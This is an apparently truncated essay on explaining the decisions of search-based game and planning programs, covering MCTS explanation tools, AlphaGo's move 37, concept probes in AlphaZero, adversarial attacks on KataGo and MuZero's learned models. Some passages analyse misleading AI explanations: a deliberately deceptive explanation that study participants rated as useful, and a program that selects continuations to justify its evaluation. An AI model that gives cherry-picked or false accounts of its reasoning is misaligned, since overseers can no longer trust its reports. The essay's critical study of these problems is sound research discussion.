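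Two robots with the same program, model and belief can therefore take different routes. Comparing the routes in the model shows only that the robot that took the bridge made the worse choice. It chose the bridge because the bridge was open in seven of its ten imagined trips.

Baier and Kaisers (2020), in *Towards Explainable MCTS*, make this argument about online search, in which a program plans each step shortly before taking it and rarely has time to find the best step. An explanation that ignores the search algorithm can't fully account for the program's choice, because two runs on the same problem may build different trees and lead to different decisions. Baier and Kaisers therefore take all their explanations from the tree.

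Experiments with Go programs show how much a program's play depends on its search. In *More Trees or Larger Trees*, Steinmetz and Gini ran tournaments of 1,000 games on a small board between the program Fuego and a fixed opponent. Fuego won 53.2% of games with 15 seconds a move and 70.3% with 120 seconds, after which more time made no clear difference. They also removed a shortcut called RAVE, which lets the search judge a move partly by simulated games in which someone played it later. Without RAVE, Fuego won only 8.3% of games at 15 seconds a move. The rules of Go were the same throughout, so they could not explain why one version played a move that another did not.

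Steinmetz and Gini also study programs that run several independent searches of the same position and combine the results, either by adding up the scores for each move or by letting each tree vote. According to *Learning to Play*, such a group of searches explores more of the tree than a single search. Agreement among the searches also indicates how much the choice depended on chance. If nine searches out of ten choose the road, chance probably had little to do with it. However, combining the searches means that no single tree explains the final choice.

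Chance also complicates the causal test, which checks whether changing the cited item would have changed the choice. If we change the item and run the search again, the choice may change by luck, so we have to compare how often each choice occurs over many runs. The robot with ten imagined trips takes the road in 83% of searches after the sensor reports "closed". Without the report, its belief is 0.2 and it takes the road in 12%. The report made the road much more likely, but not certain.

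*A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language* (2022) suggests such a test for self-driving cars. The planner would repeat its search with one of the other vehicles removed, to see whether the car's actions change. With a sampled search, one repeat per vehicle would not be enough.

### Simplifying the tree

A tree with thousands of nodes is too big to show anyone. Baier and Kaisers reduce it in two ways. Tree simplification selects the few nodes relevant to a user's question. If someone asks why the program chose d3 over b4, the smallest useful tree contains the current position, the two moves and the positions they lead to. Subtree summarisation then describes what lies below each of these nodes.

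For the summaries, the programmer lists in advance scenarios that players recognise as good or bad, such as a piece surviving or the opponent reaching a goal. The program counts how many simulations below a node reached each scenario. If a piece survives in 800 of 1,000 simulated games after d3 and in 300 of 1,000 after b4, the program can report that the piece is much safer after d3. This helps with the content test, since players know what it means to lose a piece.

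Baier and Kaisers built this for two board games, Connect Four and Breakthrough. Once the search has finished, the user can ask three kinds of question:

- **Why this move?** The program shows the principal variation, the line of play it expects, with the main alternatives at each step. It points out important features of the position and compares the chosen move with all the others taken together.
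- **Why not that move?** The program shows the line it expects after its own move next to the line it expects after the user's move, and compares how often each leads to the listed scenarios.
- **What if this happened next?** The user steps down the tree to a later position and asks the first two questions there. Near the bottom of the tree, each estimate rests on only a few simulations.

Some of these answers rest on correlations. In Connect Four, for example, the program colours each square by how strongly owning it correlates with winning in the simulated games. A player who is already winning may just happen to take a square, so a square with a strong correlation need not be a reason for the move.

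The shape of the tree is another possible source of explanations. Bustin and Goldman (2024), in *Structure and Reduction of MCTS for Explainable-AI*, measure it by entropy, which is high when the search spreads its visits evenly and low when it concentrates them. In simplified notation, the entropy of the tree below a node *s* is

$$H(s) = -\sum_a p_a \log_2 p_a + \sum_a p_a\, H(s_a)$$

Here $p_a$ is the share of visits that went to action *a*, and $s_a$ is the node that *a* leads to. For a node whose three actions received 84, 16 and 0 visits, the first sum gives 0.63 bits, compared with 1.58 for an even split. Bustin and Goldman also use entropy to cut whole branches from the tree while losing as little information as possible.

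They suggest turning the entropy into sentences for passengers in a self-driving car. If the branch below the chosen action has lower entropy than the others, the car could say that the algorithm is more confident about its later choices on this path. If it has higher entropy, the car could say that the action opens up many possibilities. Both sentences sound like reasons for the action, so the car would have a favourable explanation whether the entropy was higher or lower. MCTS usually picks the action with the most visits and doesn't compare the entropy of the branches, so neither sentence gives the cause of the choice.

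*Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) bases its explanations more closely on the rule that selected the move. The program explains its play in Ludii, a system with over 1,400 games. In one position in Gomoku, where players try to get five pieces in a row, it chose a move with an estimated 54.91% chance of winning. Ninety-five other moves had higher estimates, one of them 100%. The chosen move received 1,111 of the 4,671 simulations, so many of the others must have had very few, and a high estimate from a few simulations is unreliable.

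"It has a 55% chance of winning" would therefore be true, but it wouldn't explain the choice. The program's own explanation is that the move at 100% scored slightly worse on the statistic behind RAVE. This does better on the causal test, but it is a poor explanation for a Gomoku player, who has no use for that statistic.

Some of the program's explanations don't depend on random sampling, because its search can also prove that a position is won or lost by working through every reply. In a game of Breakthrough, the program reported that its move led to a proven win in two turns. Another run might miss the proof, but none of its samples could contradict it.

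Sironi, Wilbik and Winands (2023), in *Explainable Search*, asked 22 people which kinds of explanation they preferred for SameGame, a puzzle about clearing groups of coloured blocks. Most were AI experts who were new to the game. An explanation might give search statistics, such as a top score of 1,481 after about 3.3 million evaluations, or describe a move's effect on the board, such as creating a larger group of blocks. On a scale of 1 to 5, people rated the statistics 2.47 for usefulness and the descriptions 3.79.

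Sironi and colleagues also included a deceptive explanation, which gave bad features of the board as reasons for the recommended move and good features as reasons against another. Participants still rated it 3.55 for understandability and 3.45 for usefulness, and they rated four of the nine genuine types as less useful. Sironi and colleagues suspect that its length made it look complete and distracted people from checking it against the board. The sample is small, but the result is a strong reason not to treat ratings as a measure of understanding.

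### Turning questions into formulas

*Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (An, Baier and colleagues, 2024) applies explainable search to paratransit, in which shared vehicles pick up passengers on request. For each new request, MCTS simulates possible later requests and assigns the passenger to a vehicle. The planner earns rewards for serving trips and being punctual, and it must not overfill a vehicle or keep anyone on board too long.

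The system is meant for dispatchers who know nothing about search trees. It answers a question in four steps:

1. The dispatcher fills in a template, such as "Is it expected that [passenger 1] will be [dropped off] [too late]?"
2. The system converts the question into a formula in computation tree logic, a notation for statements about branching futures.
3. It checks the formula at the nodes of the search tree, and records where the formula fails and by how much.
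4. It puts the results into a second template, which the dispatcher reads.

For the question about lateness, the formula is

$$AG\,(t_{\text{est}} \le t_d + t_{\text{allowed}})$$

*A* means "on every path through the tree" and *G* means "at every point along the path", so the formula means that in every simulated future, the estimated arrival $t_{\text{est}}$ is no later than the requested time $t_d$ plus an allowed margin. In the paper's sample answer, the planner simulated about 150 futures and the vehicle was late in about 10% of them, by 19 to 27 minutes. The main reason given is that the vehicle makes about four other stops first.

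A single late arrival among the 150 futures makes this formula false. Elsewhere the paper translates the same question as $AG(t_{\text{est}} > t_{\text{allowed}})$, which is true only if the passenger is late in every future. When the passenger is late in 10% of the futures, both formulas are false, so the dispatcher learns very little from the yes-or-no result, and the percentage is the useful part of the answer. The percentage is not quite the probability of being late, because it also counts futures in which MCTS tries out poor decisions about later requests to see how they turn out.

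If the dispatcher asks why another vehicle didn't get the passenger, the system first checks whether that vehicle would have broken a fixed rule, such as its capacity limit. If not, it compares the two vehicles' efficiency. One sample answer gives the recommended vehicle a score of 192 and the alternative 35, then adds that the recommended one can serve more trips and is more punctual. The scores alone would fail the content test, but the two added reasons partly fix this.

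An and colleagues tested the system in a survey of 82 people. Each saw five routing problems with three kinds of explanation: a map, a drawing of the search tree, and the system's text. People rated the text highest for how well they understood it, how satisfying and complete it was, and how much it helped them judge the planner's reliability. Its lead was larger among the roughly 40% of participants who knew nothing about MCTS. People mostly asked factual questions about the simpler problems and asked more "why not" questions as the number of vehicles grew.

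Participants didn't have to predict the planner's next assignment or spot a bad one, so the survey didn't test their understanding, and the SameGame result shows how misleading ratings can be. About 73% of participants were unfamiliar with paratransit, unlike the dispatchers the system was built for. Participants rated the text about 4 out of 5 for conveying how accurate the planner was. But the text reports only the planner's own simulations, so if the model underestimates traffic, the explanation will too.

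### Adding a language model

Templates restrict what people can ask. The system in *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets users type their questions freely. One language model sorts each question about a decision into one of 26 types, and another writes the formula. Ordinary code then evaluates the formula on the tree, and a language model puts the result into words. For general questions about how the planner works, the system looks up passages in a text of about 3,000 words.

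They tested it on 620 questions, each asked three times. On an automatic measure of factual consistency, language models working alone scored between 26% and 51%, and the same models inside the system scored between 68% and 83%. The paper doesn't state whether the models working alone could see the search tree. If they couldn't, the gap shows only that a model needs the evidence to answer. *LogiEx* (2026) describes a later version in which "what if" questions start new searches. Practitioners in its user study preferred this version's explanations to the alternatives.

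Each of these systems needs an expert to define the question types, the formulas and the code that evaluates them, and to revise them when the planning problem changes. Lu and colleagues' system does not use formulas. A language model identifies the part of the saved tree that a question is about, receives the statistics for that part and writes the answer.

The explanation method was tested on FrozenLake, a small grid in which an agent crosses slippery ice to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The agent often slides in a direction it didn't choose. The answers to 15 of 21 questions passed every check, but the checks tested only whether an answer mentioned the key evidence, such as the chosen action and its risks, not whether the explanation was correct.

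The answer that the paper prints as an example shows why this matters. The question is why the agent chose Left. The answer first gives its reasons and then lists the data:

| Action | Average value | Risk in the data | Risk in the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (chosen) | −0.733 | 58.4% | not given |
| Down | −0.789 | 78.4% | 34.1% |
| Right | −0.761 | 60.0% | 60.0% |

According to the reasons in the answer, the agent rejected Down because of its high risk of 34.1%. But that figure would make Down much safer than Left, which is a reason to choose Down. The data a few lines later give Down a risk of 78.4%, which does support rejecting it. Lu and colleagues criticise the answer for being long and for omitting some of the available actions, but they don't mention the two figures. A check that looks only for a mention of risk would accept either figure.

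The answer's appeal to risk is also a doubtful explanation of the choice. MCTS selected Left because it had the best average value, and it doesn't compare risks when it selects an action. Falling into a hole presumably lowers an action's average, so the danger may well have influenced the choice indirectly. In the 2024 paratransit system, code calculates the numbers and inserts them into fixed sentences, so a number can't change between the tree and the text. A system that lets a language model write freely needs a separate check that every figure matches the tree. That check would be easy to build and would have caught the 34.1%.

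### Searching again after the choice

"Why not X?" is the hardest question for these systems, since the tree holds little information about rejected options. Most of them respond by searching again. An and colleagues start a new search from the neglected option. In one of their sample answers, the system simulates 74 futures that the planner hadn't considered, finds that the other vehicle would drop the passenger off about 33 minutes early in 84% of them, and keeps the original recommendation. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) treats "Why did you not turn right?" as a question about what would have happened if the car had turned right, and samples new journeys to answer it.

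There is no puzzle if the user asks before the program acts. Baier and Kaisers have a command that makes the program spend more simulations on a move the user suggests, and another that repeats the search assuming a certain reply from the opponent. The program can also pause a search to ask the user what to do in an important position. The new evidence can change the decision, so it can be part of the explanation.

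Suppose the robot is already on the road. It could have taken a ferry, which takes 10 minutes, or 40 if there is a queue. Its search simulated three ferry trips, two of them with a queue, which averaged 30 minutes, and used the remaining simulations on other options. When a customer asks why it didn't take the ferry, the system simulates 200 more ferry trips, which average 28 minutes. The customer hears that the road takes 20 minutes and the ferry 28, but the robot's estimate for the ferry was 30 when it chose the road.

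On one view, this answer justifies the choice without explaining it. The robot left before anyone simulated the 200 trips, and it would be on the road even if they had averaged 12 minutes, so they fail the causal test. Davidson distinguishes having a good reason from acting for that reason, and the robot didn't even have this reason when it acted. The answer also makes the choice look better founded than it was, because a customer who hears about 200 trips will expect the robot to be right about ferries nearly every time, when it relied on only three.

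Baier and Kaisers give a good example for the opposite view in their own *Explainable Search*. A chess student asks why a program recommends a timid move when it could capture the enemy queen. The search uses advanced chess knowledge and never spent time on the capture, because it leads to an obviously bad exchange. The student needs to see exactly that exchange, but it is nowhere in the tree. Baier and Kaisers conclude that explaining a search includes constructing searches that could have happened. A strong human player might also dismiss the capture without a thought and then explain this by playing through the exchange, and few people would call that an excuse made up afterwards.

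A model has countless implications, and most of them never affect a given choice. The robot's model, for example, implies how long ten ferry trips in a row would take. It is therefore too generous to defend this view on the grounds that the new search introduces no new facts about the game or the ferry and only works out more of what the program's model already implied.

The ferry example suggests a better way to divide the question, which is to separate the causes of the robot's choice from the evidence for those causes. In the robot's model, the probability of a queue is 0.6, and this number influenced the choice. Two or more of three imagined trips meet a queue in 65% of searches when the probability is 0.6, but in only 3% when it is 0.1. "The ferry usually has a queue" is therefore part of the explanation. The 200 later trips are evidence that this is true in the model, but they did not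 cause the choice, just as a medical test can reveal the cause of symptoms without causing them.

The later trips could also have averaged 16 minutes, which is what the model implies if the probability of a queue is 0.2. The ferry would then have been the better choice, and the robot would have rejected it because of two unlucky draws out of three. The new search would reveal this mistake, but only the original three trips would explain it. An honest answer has to give both sets of results and say which came first. An and colleagues' sample answer does part of this by telling the dispatcher that the 74 futures are new. Baier and Kaisers caution that even when the new search favours the user's option, the original search may have used its limited time sensibly.

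In the chess example, the program never sampled the queen capture because its chess knowledge steered the search away from it. The losing exchange explains this only if that knowledge responds to such exchanges. An engineer can test this by altering the position so that the capture is safe and running the search several more times. If the program now examines the capture, the danger kept it away. If it still ignores the capture, the exchange shows that the move was bad but isn't why the program didn't play it.

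## AlphaGo and AlphaZero: search guided by a neural network's judgement

In the last example, chess knowledge kept the program from examining the queen capture. An engineer could read that knowledge if people had written it as rules. AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and its successor AlphaZero instead store their knowledge in neural networks. The search tree contains the networks' outputs, which steer the search, but not the reasons for those outputs.

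Suppose the delivery robot loses its list of travel times and instead gets a network that estimates the expected time for the bridge from a camera image of the river. The network outputs 25 minutes, the road takes 20, and the robot takes the road. We can still explain the choice to a customer by comparing the two times. But the old robot calculated its 25 from two travel times and a belief, so anyone could work out which beliefs would have made it take the bridge. The network's estimate isn't calculated from parts like these, so we can't analyze it in the same way.

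### What the networks contribute

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind built AlphaGo. The researchers trained a policy network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the human expert's next move. On positions it had not seen, it predicted the expert's move 57.0% of the time. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself and was trained to win rather than to predict human moves. It beat the original in more than 80% of their games. The researchers then had it play itself to generate another 30 million positions, each from a different game, and trained a value network on them to predict the winner.

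The search uses the policy network's probabilities as priors, and evaluates each new position $s$ with a mixture of two numbers:

$$V(s) = (1-\lambda)\,v(s) + \lambda z$$

Here $v(s)$ is the value network's prediction and $z$ is the result of one fast playout. An equal mixture ($\lambda = 0.5$) won at least 95% of games against versions with other settings.

The search did better with priors from the original policy network than with priors from the stronger copy. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a wider range of promising moves, while the stronger network concentrates on a single best one. Because AlphaGo used the original network's priors, its prior for a move is an estimate of how likely a human expert is to play it.

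One evaluation by the value network came close to the accuracy of averaging many playouts with the stronger policy network, and took 15,000 times less computation. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher, called it "very mysterious" on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a ten-layer network can replace such a deep simulation.

The 2016 paper also shows the record behind one of AlphaGo's moves in an informal game against Fan Hui, the European champion:

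- the value network's estimate for the position after each possible move;
- each move's average value in the tree, using only the value network;
- the same average using only playouts;
- the policy network's probability for each move;
- the share of simulations that went to each move;
- the principal variation.

Fan Hui did not reply as the principal variation predicted, but in his commentary after the game he preferred the predicted reply to his own. Even a champion could therefore learn something about the position from the search record. The record shows which moves AlphaGo expected and how it rated them, but not why the value network rated the final position of a line as it did.

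Later versions have even less to inspect. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from games against itself. Like the later AlphaZero, it has one network for both the prior and the value and uses no playouts. The prior also means something different than in AlphaGo, because the network learns to predict which moves its own search will choose.

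### Move 37

AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol surprised the commentators, almost all of whom said that no human would play it. AlphaGo won the game, and won the match by four games to one.

The move is famous for having odds of 1 in 10,000. DeepMind published this figure on Google's blog at the end of the match as the chance, "based on our data", that a human would play the move. According to *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026), the engineers got the estimate by looking into the algorithm. Neither account names the part of the program that produced it, but it was most likely the policy network, which DeepMind had trained to predict human moves. Google DeepMind's page about the program, *AlphaGo*, gives the move "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used", which could suggest that AlphaGo itself was unlikely to play it.

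The figure is best read as a rough estimate of how unusual the move was for a human. A player choosing at random among the roughly 325 empty points would have played it about 30 times as often as the estimate implies, so the network had in effect learned that experts avoid moves like this one. But the network's 57% accuracy is weak evidence of how reliable its estimates are for such rare moves, because testing them would take many thousands of comparable positions.

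The prior also doesn't measure how good a move is. DeepMind's blog post gives the same odds of 1 in 10,000 for Lee Sedol's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win. In the AlphaGo Zero experiments, too, better prediction of human moves didn't mean stronger play. A network trained on human games predicted expert moves more accurately than the self-taught network, but the self-taught program was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours of training.

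The selection rule from the first section shows what the search had to add to the network's prior. This example keeps the factor *c* at 1.25, with an even position and untried moves that start with the value of an even game. After 10,000 simulations, a move with a prior of 0.5 and 5,000 visits has a bonus of 0.0125. A move with a prior of 0.0001 and no visits has the same bonus, so the search would first try it at about this point. One visit halves that bonus, and nine visits reduce it to about 0.001. From then on, the move collects visits only if its average value is higher than that of its rivals.

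AlphaGo's actual settings were different, but a move with such a low prior was very unlikely to get the most visits unless the positions after it had high values. The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017) reaches the same conclusion and attributes the high value to the value network, because the playouts used a policy trained on human moves. That attribution is less certain, because players who would never have chosen move 37 might still win from the position it creates, so the playouts could have favoured it too.

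The post also argues that the move was not inevitable. The playouts were random, so the search might never have tried it. Training was random as well, and a second AlphaGo trained the same way might have valued the move differently.

We can therefore partly explain why AlphaGo played move 37 rather than the move a professional would have played. The policy network gave the move a very low probability, but the search tried it anyway, and the positions that followed had better values than those after the alternatives. DeepMind's blog post and web page don't give the visit counts or average values that would add detail to this explanation. Even with them, we would not know why the value network gave the positions after move 37 such high values.

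Later accounts often explain the move by what happened afterwards in the game. Soha's *Từ "Nước đi 37" chấn động toàn cầu*, a Vietnamese article written in DeepMind's voice, recounts that about a hundred moves later the stone stood exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. That outcome is a good reason to admire the move, but it isn't evidence of what caused AlphaGo to choose it. For the outcome to have influenced the choice, the search would have had to follow that line of play, or the value network would have had to respond to features of the board that tend to lead to such an outcome. An engineer with the program could test this by changing the part of the board where the stone later mattered and checking whether AlphaGo's estimated value for move 37 falls.

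Lee Sedol said he had thought AlphaGo relied on probability calculation until this move convinced him it was creative. AlphaGo did choose the move by calculation, but the calculation started from numbers nobody could explain.

### Lines chosen to agree with the network

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit used AlphaGo in 2022 to argue that demands for transparent reasoning can backfire. AlphaGo's tree search is easy to follow, he wrote, because each argument in it is a sequence of board positions. The network's judgement of how promising a position is works more like a feeling, based on a huge number of past games. AlphaGo could therefore show people only the less important part of its reasoning.

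Kulveit then imagines a modified AlphaGo that justifies the network's evaluation by searching for a few continuations that agree with it. The continuations might well convince a player, but they would give the player only a superficial understanding of the evaluation.

Suppose the network gives White a 70% chance of winning, and the program plays 1,000 games from that position to find support for the estimate. White wins only 300, but the program shows the user three good wins. The user would have seen much the same games if White had won 700, so games selected this way can't help the user tell a good evaluation from a bad one. Showing the total number of wins, or three games drawn at random, would avoid this problem.

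Even an honest sample would not show why the network's output was 70%, because the games, like the 200 later ferry trips, came too late to influence it. If the user finds a better defence for Black in one of them, the evaluation stays at 70% and the program plays the same move, so the games fail the causal test. Kulveit describes the same pattern in people, who may reach a conclusion by intuition and then produce an argument for it. Refuting the argument doesn't change the conclusion, because the conclusion never depended on it.

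He adds that a grandmaster limited to the moves that are easiest to justify would play much worse, and that AlphaGo would play worse if it relied more on search and less on its network. He advises being open about where an intuition comes from, such as the experience it rests on, and continuing to use intuitions that work.

Kulveit's claim that the network is the most important part is debatable. In DeepMind's tests, the stronger policy network, without any search, won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations a move. Playing alone, AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the complete program that had beaten Fan Hui. But adding search raised AlphaGo Zero's rating to 5,185, and a lead of just 200 points means winning about three games in four. Both parts are necessary for play at that level. The argument still works if the network is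 only one of two important parts, because a change in its evaluation could change the move.

One objection to Kulveit is that the tree is no more readable than the network, because nobody could read all of the tree's board positions or all of the network's arithmetic. The reply is that the tree divides into parts that each make sense. A Go player can follow a single line of play, but a single multiplication from the network means nothing to them. Earlier programs that summarise search trees also show that the trees can be cut down to a readable size.

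The reply is right about the difference between the tree and the network, but pruning doesn't remove the network's part in the choice. The shortened tree still consists of positions with values attached, and someone has to decide which lines to keep. If a program keeps the lines that make its move look best, the result is the same as Kulveit's selected continuations.

Another response to Kulveit is to let the user propose the alternative, as Baier and Kaisers do, and have the program continue the game from there against itself. In effect, the explanation is always that the program loses when it plays the alternative. Because the user picks the alternative, the program can't choose one that makes its own move look good.

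But this can take a whole game for each question, and the result often leads to another question about a later move. The comparison shows that one move is better than another, but the player still has to work out the general idea behind it. A chess player can usually see the idea quickly when a line loses because of a blocked bishop. In Go, a good move's advantage may take a hundred moves to become visible and amount to only two points, so a player who ends up behind may have no idea which of those moves mattered.

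### Looking for chess concepts inside AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, which had learned chess without any human games. They wanted to find out what its evaluation responds to. They defined a concept as a function that assigns a number to any position, showing for example whether a player has both bishops or how freely the pieces can move. They took many concepts from the evaluation code of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and wrote 116 more.

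The team took positions from 100,000 recorded human games and trained probes to predict each concept from the network's activations, at every layer and at many stages of training. Each layer has 16,384 activations, and a penalty forced each probe to use only a few of them. The team tested the probes on 30,000 new positions. As controls, they also trained probes to predict concepts from the raw board, and to predict a random number instead of a concept. Every concept is already implicit in the raw board, so if a probe does better with the activations, the network has computed something that makes the concept easier to read.

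Probes for numerical concepts were scored by $r^2$, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average. For Stockfish's overall score, $r^2$ was above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards once the network had trained for 64,000 steps. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. Other concepts, many of them about pawns, were hard or impossible to predict.

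In 12 of the cases with the largest errors, the probe rated the position much better for White than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation code can ignore a capture in progress because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through the exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account.

The study came closest to explaining an evaluation by trying to predict the network's value output from a few concepts. When the only inputs were the differences between the two players' counts of each type of piece, the fitted weights settled near the piece values in beginners' books. With broader concepts, material began to matter after about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000.

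These results help with the content test because they relate the network's numbers to concepts chess players recognise. They help less with the causal test because, as McGrath and colleagues state, probes find correlations, not causes. A probe on the delivery robot's camera network might predict the water level from its activations even if the 25-minute estimate depended only on the colour of the barrier.

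Intervening is difficult in chess because changing one concept can change another. In some positions, removing the threat to a queen would also put the king in check. Editing the network's activations instead may put it in a state that never occurs in real play. The weights for material and mobility are averages over 100,000 positions, so they don't show why AlphaZero gave a high value to one particular position.

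### Concepts in Hex

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues added tests of whether a program uses a concept. They studied an AlphaZero-style program that plays Hex, a game in which each player tries to build a chain of pieces across the board. One of their nine concepts was the bridge, in which a player can connect two pieces through either of two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one cell, the player takes the other.

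For each concept, the researchers made 2,500 boards to train probes, and compared the results with a control in which they scrambled the cells' positions. They also made 100 boards per concept on which the program would win only if it used the concept correctly, and ran both kinds of test at 21 stages of training. By the end, the program used all the concepts for connecting pieces. It did worse with dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them, and still played useless moves in about a quarter of those tests. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the program has no reason to avoid a wasted move if it wins anyway. A commentator who assumed every move had a purpose would invent reasons for these useless moves.

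During training, the complete program with search began to pass the tests before its policy network could pass them alone, and before the probes improved. The researchers conclude that the search discovers a concept first and that training then transfers it to the network. Early in training, the reason for playing a bridge would therefore be in the search tree, as a line in which the opponent attacks and the player still connects. Later, the network can favour the right cell before the search has examined anything. If this is right, training moves the reasons for a choice from the readable search tree into the unreadable network.

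Lovering and colleagues did not test whether disrupting the network's representation of a bridge makes the program misplay one. Researchers have run a similar test on Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero. They studied ladders, in which one player chases the other's stones diagonally across the board and the outcome depends on whether a stone further along blocks the way. Using activation patching, which replaces some of a network's activations with those from another input, they found that a small set of components caused the network's judgement of whether a ladder works. One channel, a board-sized grid of activations, was by far the most important. This explains an evaluation causally, but it covers only one pattern, and the researchers ran the network without its search.

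### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Probes can only look for concepts that somebody has already defined, so they would miss any that AlphaZero has learned and people haven't. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted new concepts from AlphaZero's network and collected chess positions that illustrate each of them. Four top grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions on their own, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to others. All four did better on a final set of new positions than they had on the first.

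The four grandmasters' improvement is better evidence of understanding than the ratings in most studies of explanation, because they had to find moves. It also fits Donald Michie's standard for machine learning, which is that people should perform better with what the machine has learned. But the group was very small, and some of the gain may have come from practice with this kind of puzzle.

The grandmasters learned from examples and did not need a definition. A person can therefore learn to recognise positions in which AlphaZero prefers a certain kind of move without being able to say what those positions have in common. This passes the understanding test, because the person can now anticipate the program better, but it does not give them a reason in words.

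Schut (2025), in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, divides this kind of work into stages. Researchers decide what an explanation has to do, locate a concept in the network, check that it influences the network's behaviour, and translate it into a form people can use. The check on influence is essential if the aim is to explain AlphaZero's play, because a chess lesson based on a concept could improve a grandmaster's results even if that concept had no effect on AlphaZero's moves.

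### Wrong about the position, right about the choice

Even a badly wrong evaluation can explain a move. KataGo, an open-source Go program of the same general type, plays far better than any human. In 2022 researchers trained an opponent solely to beat it, and this opponent eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The opponent did not play good Go, but it got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then gradually surrounded the ring. Meanwhile, KataGo's estimates showed it winning comfortably, so it did not defend the ring until it was too late. People have since used the same trick to beat strong Go programs.

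KataGo played in a distant corner rather than save its stones because its network wrongly evaluated the ring as safe. This explanation passes the causal test if a correct evaluation would have led KataGo to defend. It also passes the contrast test, since a program has no reason to spend a move on stones that are not in danger. The delivery robot with the wrong time for a closed bridge was a similar case.

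More search would not necessarily have helped. Any line that stops before the capture ends with the same mistaken evaluation, and averaging thousands of such lines only makes the mistake look well supported. An explanation that listed KataGo's visit counts and its high estimated chance of winning would have described the choice accurately but badly misled the reader about the position.

The false evaluation explains why KataGo chose the move, but not why its network misjudged the position. One hypothesis concerns eyes, which are enclosed empty points. A group of stones with two eyes is safe from capture. The network may pass a partial count of eyes from each stone to its neighbours, so when the stones form a ring, it may count the same partial eye repeatedly. Several independently trained programs misjudge such rings in the same way, which suggests a shared cause, such as the design of their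 networks. Someone who wants to repair KataGo needs this kind of explanation, because knowing that one estimate was too high doesn't reveal which other positions the network will misjudge.

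## MuZero and other agents that learn their own model

AlphaZero's search tree contained ordinary chess or Go positions because people had programmed the rules, although nobody could read the network that evaluated those positions. MuZero, a successor that DeepMind published in 2019, starts without the rules. It learns a model from its own games and searches using that model. The nodes of its search tree are latent states, which are vectors of numbers that the network uses instead of a description of the board.

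Schrittwieser and colleagues report that MuZero still matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari video games, where planning programs had done poorly. But anyone who looks in MuZero's search tree for what it expected to happen after a move will find only a vector.

### Three functions and a loss

MuZero consists of three functions, all of them neural networks:

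- The representation function *h* turns recent observations, such as images of the board or screen, into a latent state.
- The dynamics function *g* takes a latent state and an action, and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state.
- The prediction function *f* takes a latent state and returns a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position.

For each move, *h* runs once to produce the root of the search tree. After that, the search uses only *g* and *f*, so every later node is a prediction built on earlier predictions.

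Training works on stretches of recorded games. *h* encodes the starting position, and *g* then steps through the next five actions that MuZero actually played. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, adds up the errors along the way:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{k=0}^{5} \left[\, l^r(u_k, r_k) + l^v(z_k, v_k) + l^p(\pi_k, p_k) \,\right] + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Each *l* measures the gap between a target and a prediction made *k* steps ahead:

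- $r_k$ is the predicted reward and $u_k$ the reward that MuZero received.
- $v_k$ is the predicted value. In board games its target $z_k$ is the result of the game. In Atari games it is the reward collected over the next few steps plus the search's estimate of what comes after.
- $p_k$ is the predicted policy, and $\pi_k$ gives the share of visits that the search gave to each action.

The last term keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small. No term compares a latent state with the actual position after *k* moves. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent can therefore "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics" that make its planning most accurate.

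### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define precisely what such a model has to get right. They start from a calculation that planners repeat constantly, the Bellman update:

$$(T_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma\, v(s') \,\right]$$

Starting in state *s*, the planner picks an action using the policy $\pi$, collects the reward *r*, and adds the value *v* of the next state *s′*, multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 so that later rewards count for less. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions *v*, if this calculation always gives the same result with both models.

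Requiring a model to match the environment for more policies and functions leaves fewer models that qualify, until only a perfect description of the environment remains. A demanding enough training scheme would therefore force the model to describe the world, which would help explain the agent's choices. But Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) prove in *Proper Value Equivalence* that a planner only needs a model that gives the right expected total reward for every policy. Many different models usually meet this condition, and a policy that is optimal in any of them is optimal in the real environment. Grimm and colleagues also argue that, under mild assumptions, training MuZero minimises an upper bound on the model's error by this standard.

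A model can qualify whatever it predicts about features of the world that never affect the reward. The delivery robot's model could predict that the sky turns green whenever the robot crosses the river, and the robot would still choose the best route every day.

### Two worlds, one latent state

Suppose the delivery robot works like MuZero. It has a camera pointed at the river and receives a reward of minus one for each minute of travel. On Monday the barrier is down and the bridge is empty. On Tuesday the barrier is up, but a queue of lorries fills the bridge.

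| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
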